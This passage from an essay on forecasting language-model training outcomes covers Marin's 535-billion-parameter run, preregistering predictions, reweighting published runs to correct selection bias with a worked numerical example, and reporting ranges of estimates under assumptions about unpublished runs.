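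The forecast for the 535-billion-parameter run is harder to evaluate. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a prediction, based on runs 300 times smaller, of the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss on many kinds of text. Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs Marin's engineers, called the prediction a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during training.

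According to Dial, the run included an update to the data mixture, a second phase with another mixture, and two increases in the length of text the model could process, from about 4,000 to 16,000 and then 65,000 tokens. If the final score is better than predicted, outsiders can't easily tell whether the changes helped or the original forecast was too pessimistic. The prediction also might not be a true lower bound, because a change that helps with other tasks could make the Paloma score worse. In Marin's 8B run, the loss on one set of web text rose after the team changed the data mixture.

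A team could avoid much of this problem by registering predictions for several points in the run and scoring the last one before any unplanned change. It would need to specify in advance the exact metric and what happens if the run fails. It would also have to report every registered prediction, or the published forecasts would themselves be a selection of the best.

Registration doesn't restore runs missing from the data behind the forecast. Marin's results also cover only its own recipes, so they are weak evidence about pools of unrelated projects.

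### Reweighting the published runs

A forecaster can give more weight to the kinds of runs that are less likely to reach the pool. The usual weight is one divided by the probability that a run of that kind reaches it.

Suppose that a project did 50 runs with a loss of 2.65 and 50 with a loss of 2.75. It published 80% of the better group and 20% of the worse one:

| Loss | Runs done | Runs published | Weight per run | Total weight |
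|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 50 | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| 2.75 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 50 |

The simple average of the 50 published runs is 2.67, while the weighted average is the correct 2.70. But the weighted average is less precise, because it depends heavily on the ten worse runs. It is about as precise as an average of 32 equally weighted runs.

The probabilities are hard to estimate. Collectors can estimate them for the collection stage if they keep a list of the records they excluded. For example, Zhao and colleagues checked 4,898 records for curve quality, and 3,024 passed. They could calculate this share separately for each source and type of training. Outsiders have no such list for runs that a project never released.

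Reweighting also fails if a kind of run has no chance of being in the pool. In the best-of-ten example, the other nine runs never appear, so reweighting the published run can't recover their losses. Similarly, reweighting can't make a pool without frontier runs representative of them.

### Reporting a range

When the probabilities are unknown, a forecaster can calculate the result under several assumptions about the missing runs. Suppose a project launched 100 runs and published 80, of which 4 failed. The overall failure rate is 4% if none of the missing 20 failed and 24% if all of them did. Without more information, the forecaster should report the whole range. If the project confirms that at least 10 of the missing runs finished normally, the upper limit falls to 14%.

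The same approach works for the best-of-ten example. A forecaster who sees an average large-run loss of 2.62, and thinks each published run was the best of one to ten runs, can put the true mean between 2.62 and 2.70 and the gain from scaling between 0.30 and 0.38. This requires an estimate of the standard deviation and a defensible limit on the number of hidden runs.

For a closed model, the range could cover different assumptions about the company's recipe. If a forecaster thinks the recipe is between one and seven times as efficient as the public one, a planned run of 10²⁵ FLOPs should have a loss between the open curve's values at 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Seven is close to the 6.7-fold theoretical improvement that Marin reported between two of its own recipes, but the open record sets no upper limit on how efficient a private recipe could be.
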